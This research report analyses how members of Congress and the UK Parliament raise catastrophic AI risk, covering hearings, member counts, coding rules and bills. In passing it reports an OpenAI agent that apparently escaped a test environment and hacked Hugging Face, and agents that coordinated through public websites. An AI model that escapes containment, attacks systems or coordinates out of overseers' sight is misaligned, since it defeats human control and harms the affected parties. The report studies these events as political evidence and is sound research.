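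The Homeland Security subcommittee's public hearing followed on 4 June, two days after President Trump signed an executive order on the subject. Hendrix published a transcript. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, gave the most explicit warning. He asked what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to people who wanted to "make critical infrastructure inoperable to cause mass chaos", or sold it to Vladimir Putin. Large financial institutions had told him that Mythos found thousands of flaws they had not known about. He thought voluntary vetting of new models was dangerous. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, preferred the voluntary approach because he wanted defenders to have wide access.

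Ogles returned to infrastructure near the end and asked how real the danger was that China could "start flipping switches" in energy and water systems to create chaos. His opening remarks had only implied disruption on that scale. Vince Fong, a California Republican, worried that an attack on a water supplier or the grid would also affect nearby military bases.

Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat, spoke mostly about surveillance, but she also asked who would be responsible if an autonomous AI system protecting a city's water supply made a mistake and caused a failure. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said he didn't know. Her question is difficult to code. It describes the failure of a vital system, but the cause is an error and only one city is affected, so it gets neither the cyber code nor the loss-of-control code.

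A reader who saw only the headline of the House Homeland Security Committee's own summary, *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), would not expect any of this. The unofficial transcript sometimes spells the model's name "Methos", so a search for "Mythos" would miss those mentions.

Later that month, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. If it did stop, witnesses would have fewer independent results to cite and might say less about these risks even if the risks were growing.

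The July incidents made cyberattacks and loss of control harder to separate. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that Senator Josh Hawley was planning to investigate OpenAI's part in an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hawley described this as AI models "going rogue". A break-in that an AI system carries out without instructions may do as little damage as an ordinary cyberattack directed by a person, but it is evidence about loss of control. Coders should therefore record who or what started the attack.

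### How the definition changes the result

The table applies three definitions to the March 2025 and June 2026 hearings. A question round covers everything a member said in one turn at questioning, excluding the witnesses' answers. One coder assigned the codes as an illustration, and nobody has checked them independently.

| Statements coded | Total | Extinction or loss of control only | Adding biological and cyber threats of stated scale | Adding those of implied scale too |
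|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, March 2025: opening statements | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| House, June 2026: opening statements | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| House, June 2026: question rounds | 9 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The choice of definition does not affect the result for the March 2025 hearing. Mitre is the only speaker there who expressed catastrophic concern, and he counts under every definition because he raised loss of control. At the June 2026 hearing, the share of statements that express catastrophic concern is zero under the first definition, 13 percent under the second and 33 percent under the third. Counting every mention of an AI-aided attack, however small, would raise the share to about half.

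Some of these codes are debatable. In March 2025, Rounds mentioned recent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and a generous coder might link them to AI and count a second statement. In his closing remarks in June 2026, Ogles said the last thing anyone wanted was to create Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, "or an observation tool that suddenly gets away from us". He was replying to a point about government surveillance, and the table excludes his closing remarks.

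The definition of catastrophe affects both the share of speakers who raise it and how that share changes over time. At the July 2023 Senate hearing, four of the six opening speakers expressed concern about extinction or loss of control. Amodei and Richard Blumenthal, who both raised biological risks, were among those four, so counting biological risks does not add either of them to the total. Between that hearing and the one in June 2026, the share of opening speakers who raised catastrophe fell from 67 percent to zero under the narrowest definition, and from at least 67 percent to 33 percent under the broadest. These are two hand-picked hearings in different chambers, so they are weak evidence about Congress as a whole. But a full count could also show a steeper fall under the narrowest definition if speakers have moved from talking about extinction to talking about power grids.

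### Why members may avoid the word "extinction"

Members have practical reasons to talk about pandemics and blackouts. Everyone in Congress has lived through a pandemic. A subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure oversees an agency that helps protect the grid and water systems and can question it about that work, but no agency is responsible for preventing human extinction. Attacks on infrastructure also involve a human enemy, often China, so members can worry about them without believing that an AI system might act against people on its own.

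Amodei made a similar point in 2023. He admitted that long-term risks "might sound like science fiction", but thought they were at least potentially real. He considered them too abstract and distant for lawmakers to tackle directly, and suggested working on more immediate dangers as practice. A member who took this advice would talk about biological weapons partly out of concern about extinction, but a transcript would show only the discussion of biological weapons.

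There is some evidence that this happens. LaCasse cites anonymous sources who said that three senators were negotiating an AI safety bill in September 2026 largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned and warned of human extinction. One of the three, Amy Klobuchar, publicly described the bill as "commonsense guardrails to address the risks posed by AI systems". Under the codebook, that description expresses no catastrophic concern. However, coders should not guess at private motives, and many members who talk about the grid probably have no larger concern in mind.

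### A broad or a narrow definition?

The best argument for a broad definition is that an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people without threatening humanity's survival, so a measure of catastrophic concern that left it out would be hard to defend. The policies also overlap, since the signers of the May 2026 letter asked for tests of dangerous abilities, secure models and early warning of sudden progress, and someone who mainly feared loss of control would want much the same. A narrow definition would make their letter look like routine work on software.

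The case for a narrow definition is stronger for cyber than for biology. Sandra Joyce told the June hearing that foreign hackers were inside American infrastructure before these models existed. Members would be talking about those hackers even without AI. Joyce also said criminals can already write exploits with less powerful models. Cable said Mythos was finding kinds of flaws that people have known about for decades, though he also said the new models were more than hype. According to Lawfare, some cyber experts dismissed the panic over Mythos as premature. If they are right, a broad measure would have risen in 2026 partly because Congress became interested in patching software.

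A study should publish one figure for extinction and loss of control, another for biological and cyber threats, and a third for statements that express either, with each statement counted once. For the biological and cyber figure, it is better to count only statements that indicate the scale of the harm. A warning that the water could stop running would count, but a mention of "critical infrastructure" alone would not, because it is a stock phrase at cybersecurity hearings and appears in the title of the June 2026 one. This rule is too strict for some statements about biology, because speakers often say "biological weapon" and assume everyone knows how many people it could kill. The study should list those statements separately so that readers can add them back.

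## Which members of Congress raise catastrophic risk?

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were prominent in both 2023 and 2026. Several people have tried to count the other members who share their concern. The totals range from about three to about 40, mostly because people counted different things.

### Scoring every member with language models

A blogger published the most complete attempt at an answer in January 2026. The blogger used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, with web search to look up what every sitting member had said publicly about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o was then used to score each member on how seriously they take AGI, how much they worry about existential risk, and how far they see AI as a contest with China. The blogger plotted these scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress. The project cost about $300.

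On the China scale, 0 meant that a member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant, 50 meant that China was one motive among several, and 100 meant that it was the only motive. For existential risk, GPT-4o had instructions to look for danger to humanity, not just to the United States, which removes one ambiguity in the word "existential".

Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the plots omit them. Some may have no interest in AI, while others may get little press. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, with no obvious party split. The existential-risk scores looked mostly like noise, except that most of the highest scorers were Democrats. Both parties talked a great deal about China, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China.

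The blogger also listed the members who take AGI seriously, with a short verdict on each. Here are those verdicts sorted by party.

| Party | Members listed | Worried about safety | Partly or possibly worried | Not clearly worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Republicans | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Independent (Bernie Sanders) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two Republicans are Hawley and Nathaniel Moran. If party made no difference, a gap as wide as eight to two would occur only about 2 percent of the time. Including the doubtful cases makes it nine to four, and a gap that wide would occur about 6 percent of the time. The blogger presumably knew each member's party when writing the verdicts, which could have widened the gap.

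Three of the members most concerned about safety have some technical training. Bill Foster is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning. The blogger took this as a sign that people who know the technology fear it. But all three are Democrats, and Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders reached similar views without such training.

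The blogger acknowledged that summarising people's beliefs is subjective, that politicians change their minds, and that a language model did much of the programming. The blogger checked the quotations in the post against their sources and found at least one minor mistake in the wider data. The scores were only spot-checked, and they looked reasonable but noisy. Moderates also seemed to worry less than members at either end of the political spectrum, but the blogger thought the sample was too small to rely on.

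The list also applies a looser standard than the hearings codebook. The post prints a quotation for 20 of the 21 members, and on one reading only six of those quotations clearly express concern about one of the four catastrophic subjects. The six are from Sanders, Beyer, Brad Sherman, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, Jill Tokuda and Mike Rounds, the only Republican among them. In his quotation, Eric Burlison says only that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies. Other remarks by the same people would easily meet the codebook's standard. Lieu, for example, has said that AI could literally destroy the world.

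### When one remark is enough

The list of members can't show how often catastrophe comes up at hearings, because it also draws on speeches, interviews, social media and other material found through a search engine. It also gives a member who spoke once the same weight as one who raises the subject every month. The blogger notes that Tokuda's inclusion is based on very few statements, and the one quoted in the post comes from the June 2025 hearing that Transformer covered. The list includes Dan Crenshaw, the member with no quotation, because of a 2023 podcast he recorded with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

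The list also leaves out John Kennedy, who in May 2023 asked witnesses at a Senate hearing to assume that AI might be used to kill everyone. Eli Crane, who asked the most direct question at the House roundtable held three months after the study appeared, is also missing.

Advocates' lists can use an even looser standard. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, includes Nancy Mace's opening remarks at the September 2025 House hearing. Mace said that some experts expect AGI within a few years and that others think it is decades away or impossible. She wanted Congress to prepare "before it is too late", but she didn't say for what. Under the codebook, her remarks would count as a mention of AGI but not as concern about catastrophe. The January study also counted her as taking AGI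 seriously but worrying only about losing to China.

### Where the figure of 40 members comes from

By the summer of 2026, a larger count was circulating, of 40 sitting members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. It appears in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank. The essay argues that people worried about AI should spend more time talking to policymakers, and its author warns readers to take into account that CeSIA does this work itself.

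The essay credits the number to a tracker from the AI Policy Network (AIPN). Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* describes AIPN as a nonprofit that lobbies Congress on subjects including the risks of uncontrolled superintelligence. Mark Beall, whose testimony prompted Tokuda's remark in June 2025, is its president of government affairs. AIPN therefore has good reason to notice members' relevant remarks, but also an interest in showing that the number is growing.

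The figure counts members who have discussed either subject in public at least once, whether or not they were worried. The essay sorts policymakers into four levels, from knowing that serious people see a problem to championing safety even when it hurts them politically, and places the 40 members' public discussions at the lowest two. Only about three members reach the top level. In a later comment, the author gives the total as 39, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. Sanders, an independent, may be the fortieth if he wasn't counted as a Democrat.

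The essay also overstates the growth. It says the number of members rose from "a handful" in early 2023, doubling roughly every 5.5 months. At that rate, a single member in early 2023 would have become more than 150 by mid-2026. Growth from one member to 40 would mean doubling every seven or eight months, and growth from five to 40 would mean doubling about every 13 months. The 5.5-month rate might fit some shorter part of the period.

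The difference between the January study's 20 members and the later 40 also doesn't show that concern doubled in six months. A member can be counted among the 40 for mentioning AGI once, while the January study required some sign of taking it seriously. Because the count of 40 is cumulative, it can fall only when someone leaves Congress. It would be the same if all 40 had spoken in 2023 and said nothing since, so it can't show whether concern faded.

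### How to code a question

Hearings allow a better measure, because members have to decide in public what to ask. Questions also come from members who would never give a speech on AI. A coder should record four things about each question:

- who asked it, their party, and which witness they chose;
- whether the member named a catastrophe;
- whether the question invited an answer about catastrophe or closed one off;
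- whether the member followed up, switched to another danger, moved on or ran out of time.

A question is inviting if a witness who fears a catastrophe could say so in a direct answer. It is closed if the witness could not, either because the member wants a yes or no or because the member asks only about benefits.

In the September 2025 transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, for example, Mace asked Samuel Hammond, the think-tank economist, when AI would be able to build its own successors. She then asked what the biggest concern would be "when we do hit that milestone". Hammond answered, "That we lose control in some manner." He meant losing control of either the AIs themselves or the spread of powerful abilities that institutions couldn't adapt to.

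Mace took up the second possibility and said she pictured something that could hack "every grid everywhere all at the same time". Hammond agreed that there would be attacks on critical infrastructure, but added a more everyday example of a student hacking a school where the gym teacher is also the IT administrator. Mace mentioned personal medical records and called this one of her greatest concerns "on the cyber side" before her time ran out.

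Mace's question was inviting but named no catastrophe, so it does not count as concern. Hammond's answer is coded as loss of control. Mace's reply is coded as cyber, because she described vast harm and treated it as a real possibility, so the follow-up is coded as "switched to another danger". Her remark about medical records falls below the threshold for catastrophe. Within about a minute, the conversation moved from losing control of AI to leaked files, though nobody dismissed the larger danger.

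Mace would have no catastrophe code if the coder had used only her opening statement. Crediting her with Hammond's words because she prompted them would have given her a code for loss of control, which she never discussed. The exchange also supplements the January study's conclusion that she worried only about China.

In a second round of questions later in the hearing, Mace began with Nvidia's chips, then asked each witness whether China was the greatest threat. Hammond, who had earlier named loss of control as the biggest concern, had said only "Certainly on the chip" when Mace turned to the next witness.

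The table compares five questions from the hearing. They are a selection, so they don't show what share of all the questions were inviting.

| Question | Catastrophe named? | Inviting or closed? | What the member did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mace: What is the biggest concern when AI builds its own successors? | No | Inviting | Switched to hacking |
| McGuire: Are the stakes very high, yes or no? | No | Closed | Asked about the workforce |
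| Burlison: What recent successes has AI had in improving itself? | No | Closed | Moved to jobs |
| Crane: What regulations would be responsible? | No | Inviting | Ended his questions |
| Mace: Is China the greatest threat? | No | Closed | Asked what would happen if China won |

John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, relied heavily on yes-or-no questions. All three witnesses agreed that the stakes were very high but had no chance to say what was at stake. When McGuire asked whether the country needed the best possible workforce, Hammond said yes, then wondered what the workforce would look like "when AIs can do everything". McGuire said he was with him and moved on to colour-blind hiring. McGuire also said Hammond had predicted that the singularity, the point at which AIs build their own successors, would come in 2026. Hammond had just called that date aggressive and leaned towards 2029, so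 coders should take a witness's views from the witness's own words.

Burlison came closest to raising loss of control in a question. He read out a passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind and be the last invention people need ever make. He left out the end of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He then asked about AI's recent successes.

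Crane's question gave Hammond the most freedom to answer. Hammond called for close monitoring of the most advanced systems, more research on controlling them, and protection of America's lead in chips. He said companies were investing too little in control. Crane thanked him and yielded back his time. Crane's question at the roundtable seven months later, quoted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, was very inviting, and this time Crane named the danger himself.

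Members can also avoid an answer by choosing whom to ask. Shontel Brown, the senior Democrat, asked all her first-round questions of Nicol Turner Lee, who had told the subcommittee she was far more sceptical than some about AGI and existential threats. Brown asked about bias and jobs, so she may not have been avoiding anything. But a coder who looked only at the wording of her questions would miss that Hammond had no chance to answer them.

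The five-minute limit makes a missing follow-up hard to interpret. Mace said she could have talked all day, and the transcript supports this, so it would be unfair to count her as dropping the subject in the first round. A fairer measure would be how often members followed up on an inviting question when they had time left.

### Is the concern becoming partisan?

Members' views of AI in general have split by party. In June 2026, NOTUS published *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, in which the journalist Anusha Mathur classified the views of 256 members based on their statements and bills (her party totals add up to 255). Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent held the opposite view.

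Mathur calls her method inherently subjective, and she emailed every office to ask whether it agreed with her label. Her first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. Dave Min was in that group because of his warning at the April roundtable, but she moved him to the mixed group after his office sent a milder statement that also praised AI's benefits. A label based on one striking remark can therefore be wrong even when the quotation is accurate.

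Her categories also don't measure concern about catastrophe, since a member can be enthusiastic about AI and still fear what it might do. Vince Fong, a California Republican, told her that more regulation would stifle innovation. In the same month, at the House hearing on AI and cybersecurity, he worried about attacks on the water supply and the power grid.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff suggest what might turn that fear into a party issue. Studying AI policy in US states, they identified four possible triggers: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined four cases of AI regulation passed between 2019 and 2022.

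Asked to choose between two statements, 76 percent of the Democratic legislators and 70 percent of the Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address. The parties disagreed more about the remedy, with 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

The case studies show how the same technology can unite or divide a legislature. In Idaho, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first talked about racial bias and met resistance. They then emphasized transparency instead and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurance pricing set civil rights groups against insurers and passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a stricter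 bill on facial recognition won some Republican support. Academics were the largest group of witnesses on that bill, whereas none had testified on the insurance bill.

On this account, catastrophic risk should divide the parties less than bias does, at least at first. Neither party has a long-standing position on AI escaping human control, and many of the people who warn about it are researchers. Disagreement should grow as members move from describing the danger to proposing laws. However, the survey by Jacobson and colleagues did not ask about catastrophe and ended before ChatGPT came out, and only about 2 percent of the legislators they contacted replied. The survey is therefore more useful for suggesting what to look for in Congress than for predicting what will happen there.

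The 2026 proposals only partly fit the prediction. The strictest came from the left. On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development. OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports a maximum prison sentence of 20 years and a pause that would last until regulations were in place. Sanders defined superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and able to operate "beyond our control", so his announcement clearly counts as concern about loss of control.

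Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, and his position as outside the usual left-right spectrum. That fairly describes the argument, since people of very different politics fear superintelligence, but neither of the bill's sponsors is a Republican. The bill was also less settled than some headlines implied. The full text was not out when the sponsors announced it, and about a week later Common Dreams quoted Sanders as saying he would "soon be introducing" it.

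Other proposals involved members of both parties. The table lists five that members had announced or were working on in 2026, chosen because they deal with advanced AI systems that could do serious harm.

| Proposal | Members behind it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Let officials order companies to shut down dangerous models |
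| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Require tests before release, including for loss of control |
| Senate bill under negotiation | Cruz and Thune (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Regulate AI's catastrophic risks |
| House AI safety bill | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Allow federal intervention and require transparency |

Members of both parties back four of the five bills, and some of those four would give the government considerable power over private companies. According to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026), the Kill Switch Act lets the Department of Homeland Security step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. This definition is broader than the codebook's, since a company that can obey a shutdown order still has some control. However,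 a pair of sponsors shows only that one member of each party supports the idea, and members often look for a partner from the other party so that a bill won't look partisan.

Hawley's inquiry is good evidence that a Republican can pursue the subject hard. On 9 September he wrote to OpenAI to ask how one of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Blumenthal sent a separate letter about reports that the agents had used public websites to coordinate. Rozen reported that Democrats led that week's calls for new AI rules and that a smaller number of Republicans joined them, including Moran, Cruz and Anna Paulina Luna. The week's news began when an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, so members of both parties were responding to the same event.

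Some of the sharpest disputes are within the Democratic Party. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* reports that Democrats criticised Lori Trahan because a draft of her bill with Jay Obernolte could have limited state AI laws. *AI's economic reckoning* describes a similar split over data centres. Frank Pallone wants to freeze their construction, while Josh Gottheimer, a moderate, wants to keep building so that the United States can lead. A member could take either side in these disputes without having a view on extinction risk.

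The evidence so far suggests that members of both parties are concerned about catastrophe, although Democrats are more likely to voice the strongest fears and the parties differ over how much to regulate. The near-even party split among the 39 members in the AI Policy Network's count supports this, but the count includes members who only discussed the subject.

Hearing transcripts could test this more fairly than lists of members. Because the majority party supplies the chair and most of the witnesses, a count of turns would partly measure who controls Congress. It would be better to compare Republicans and Democrats in the question rounds of the same hearing, where they have roughly equal time and face the same witnesses. A researcher could then report the share of each party's members who named a catastrophe, the share who asked a question that invited a witness to discuss one, and the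 share who followed up when they got an alarming answer. If Democrats were ahead on all three under chairs of both parties, the concern would be partisan for reasons other than the choice of witnesses or the chair's party.

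## What does the record of the UK Parliament show?

In the UK, most of the explicit talk of catastrophe comes from debates, in which members speak for themselves. Committee witnesses have said less about it, with a few striking exceptions, so the two kinds of record need separate counts. Party seems to matter less than it does in Congress. In one Lords debate that lasted under an hour, peers from three parties and peers with no party warned about losing control of AI. The bigger complication is that campaigners helped to prepare some of the speeches.

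### The committees in 2023

In 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee held an inquiry into how to govern AI. On 8 November, the week after the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it questioned Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior civil servant. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records the session.

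Greg Clark, the chair, began by asking what "safety" meant. Clifford put misuse first, saying that powerful systems would soon be available to almost anyone, including people who wish the country harm. He then mentioned the "more catastrophic risks" of handing more and more of society's processes over to AI. He added that the summit had also discussed bias and discrimination, and Clark asked whether these were really safety risks. Clifford said they were "very much" dimensions of safety, along with misinformation and election interference.

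A search of British records for "AI safety" will therefore find much material about bias. The term is still broad. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October, Rough (2026) describes the term as covering ways of reducing potential risks from AI in general, and notes that people disagree about what those risks are and how likely they are.

Clifford's evidence still counts as concern about catastrophic risk. He said governments needed to find out whether models could help someone plan a biological attack from start to finish or carry out a large cyberattack. He thought the risk from existing models was relatively low, but expected developers to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the next ones. He also rejected the usual division between short-term and long-term risks, arguing that 12 months is a long time in AI.

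Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for science, and her permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, appeared on 13 December in another session of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. Clark asked why the government had not brought in a law requiring regulators to follow its AI principles. Donelan replied that rushing to legislate might stifle innovation, and that the government first needed to understand "exactly what the risks are". She mentioned risks repeatedly in that opening exchange without naming any. A search for "risk" or "safety" would score the exchange highly, but under the codebook it receives only the innovation code. Clark came a little closer to a warning when he compared AI with Covid and said nobody knew where the threat would come from, a remark that belongs on the list of unspecified warnings.

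The House of Lords held its own inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) records the first public session, on 12 September 2023. Lord Hall asked the four witnesses what was hype, what was real, and what risks and opportunities they saw over the next three years.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, was most concerned about power. He asked who would build and control the models, and warned that big technology companies might shape regulation to protect themselves. He also mentioned bad actors who spread false information. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, listed mass disinformation, sudden effects on jobs, and the spread of large, sophisticated cyberattacks. Ben Brooks of Stability AI objected to the focus on an arms race for ever larger models,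 which he thought overlooked other trends.

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, said AI was underhyped. He said investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had grown from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade, and the computing power available to a single model had grown 100 million times. He described a race between companies and countries and asked how safe the spread of these systems would be. He didn't say what might go wrong, so his answer to the committee gets no catastrophic code, even though he had written an essay in the *Financial Times* that April arguing for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

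None of the four put extinction first, partly because of the question they were asked. Baroness Stowell, the chair, had said the inquiry would concentrate on the next three years, and most people who feared extinction from AI were thinking of a longer period. The committee's final report, published in February 2024, judged it almost certain that existential risks would not appear within three years and highly likely that they would not within ten. The Commons committee's interim report of August 2023 had listed twelve challenges for AI governance, starting with bias and ending with existential risk.

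### The human rights inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025. It held ten oral evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Two of the sessions, held seven weeks apart with the same chair, are useful to compare because their witnesses held very different views.

In the Joint Committee on Human Rights transcript for 29 October 2025, the first panel talked mainly about harms that already exist. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, said the UK regulated AI "only incidentally and not well". The harms he mentioned included deepfakes of real people and automated decisions that discriminate. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, doubted that regulators had the skills they needed, and mentioned people who had killed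 themselves after talking to chatbots.

Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, described a Norwegian man whom a chatbot had falsely accused of murdering two of his children. Fong thought people were a little distracted by artificial general intelligence, and said, "That is not the issue here." He was worried about software that convincingly passes for a person. Under the codebook, his remark about artificial general intelligence counts as a dismissal.

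In a post reproduced in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Alton, 2025), Lord Alton said that he had nevertheless quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on the existential threats from AI while chairing the inquiry that week.

On 17 December the committee heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who studies AI's effects on work and education. Alton opened by saying many people worried about AI that could design new pathogens. He then quoted Hawking's view that slow biological evolution would leave humans unable to compete, and wondered what that meant for the human race.

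Yampolskiy argued that no AI company had explained how it would control a superintelligent system. He compared the gap between such a system and the cleverest people to the gap between humans and squirrels, and said the best option was never to build one. He suggested that governments could borrow from the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that companies could still make a fortune from narrow tools, such as software that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training data could help distinguish research on general systems from research on narrow tools, he said, because a general system needs almost all the data there is, while a biology tool may need only DNA. He admitted that this would, at best, delay the problem.

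Mollick expected large changes to work and education even if AI development stopped that day. He was more sceptical about superintelligence, but said nobody could dismiss the chance of a massively destructive system. He gave the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of how badly experts forecast AI. Two companies' systems won gold in 2025, but in 2022 the best forecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of doing so by then, and insiders had given it 8 percent.

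Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked the most direct question. Someone had sent him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, and he had read the introduction. He asked the witnesses to rate their concern from one to ten. Yampolskiy answered, "Eleven." Mollick put himself at four or five, but asked members not to let his five stop them listening to "the 11s". Swayne also asked about stocking up and building a bunker. The transcript can't show whether he was joking, but his question counts as concern because he tied it to the right to life.

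Yampolskiy later remarked that the witnesses' average was about eight. The arithmetic is correct, but the average is misleading because neither witness's figure was near eight. Two more witnesses like Fong would have lowered the average sharply without anyone changing their mind.

The transcript has eight numbered questions. On one coder's reading, members raised catastrophe in two of them, Alton's and Swayne's, while Yampolskiy raised it in his answers to six, including when Baroness Lawrence asked whether big technology companies could regulate themselves and when Lord Dholakia asked for two recommendations to the government. So the choice of witness greatly affected how much the committee heard about catastrophe, although the chair also raised it unprompted.

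Other sessions had a wider range of witnesses. The inquiry page of the Joint Committee on Human Rights lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, three regulators and the AI minister among the witnesses in January and February 2026. It also lists Iulian Serban of LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026. The report's summary concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, and calls for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. It does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Yampolskiy had asked for a ban on developing a technology rather than on certain uses.

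The committee's report covers human rights law because that is the committee's remit, so it does not show that the committee had dismissed his warning. The committee's chair by then, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the country was unprepared for the consequences of AI, "however potentially dire they may be". Outside the committee, he sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence. The day after the report came out, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, to support the bill. The government said a ban was not the right approach.

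### Sixteen speeches in Westminster Hall

On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, where the Commons holds debates without voting on the subject. Hansard (2025) records speeches by 16 members, including the minister but excluding short interventions and the closing reply. The table shows how one coder sorted the speeches by main concern. It is illustrative, and several speeches could fit another category.

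| Main concern | Speakers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, children and harmful content | Charters, Dodds, Darlington, Collins | 4 |
| Growth, innovation and national strength | Sewards, Spencer, Narayan | 3 |
| Extinction or loss of control | Mohamed, Lake | 2 |
| Misinformation and scams | Khan, Shannon | 2 |
| Jobs and creative work | Duncan-Jordan, Evans | 2 |
| How to regulate AI | Adam, Wrigley | 2 |
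| Bias | Russell | 1 |

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, had secured the debate. He divided his speech into "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world", and said AI might end the human species. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, called for a worldwide ban on superintelligence until people can understand and control it. He wanted the government to bring the United States and China together for another safety summit.

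Only two of the 16 speeches, or about 13 percent, were mainly about catastrophe. Counting any speech that touched on loss of control would add three doubtful cases and raise the share to 31 percent. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, spent most of her time on bias against women, but she began with AI that seems able to copy itself and that armed forces are building into military hardware. Ayoub Khan and Neil Duncan-Jordan also spoke of technology that people can't control.

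Counting by time gives a similar figure, but for a different reason. Mohamed had 24 minutes, including interventions, because he opened the debate, while most other speakers had about three. He and Lake together took up 27 of the 86 minutes before the closing reply, or 31 percent, although Mohamed spent a good part of his time on hospitals, scams and energy demand.

The debate quickly moved away from extinction risk. Mohamed read out the 2023 statement in which AI researchers and company leaders said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This was the strongest warning of the afternoon, but the next MP to intervene, Julie Minns, did not respond to it directly. She raised another risk, that AI might mistranslate British Sign Language, which is a real problem for the people it affects.

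Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, did respond to the members who had talked about existential risk. He rejected international rules on AI as a remedy because he thought it naive to expect hostile states to follow them, and he wanted the UK to build up its own abilities quickly. He said little about the danger itself. Kanishka Narayan, the minister, talked about growth, existing laws and the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. He did not mention superintelligence.

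### Five occasions in the House of Lords

The Lords returned to the subject at least five times between 8 January and 3 February 2026, in two debates and three oral questions. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, initiated the first debate. He asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable, after the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had warned that future systems might evade human control.

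Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity (Hansard, 2026). He wanted the government to publicly recognise it as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK, and champion an international ban. One coder judged that seven of the 13 speakers clearly expressed concern about extinction or loss of control: three Conservatives (Fairfax, Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Harding), Baroness Ritchie of Labour, Lord Clement-Jones of the Liberal Democrats, and Baroness Foster and Baroness Cass, who belong to no party.

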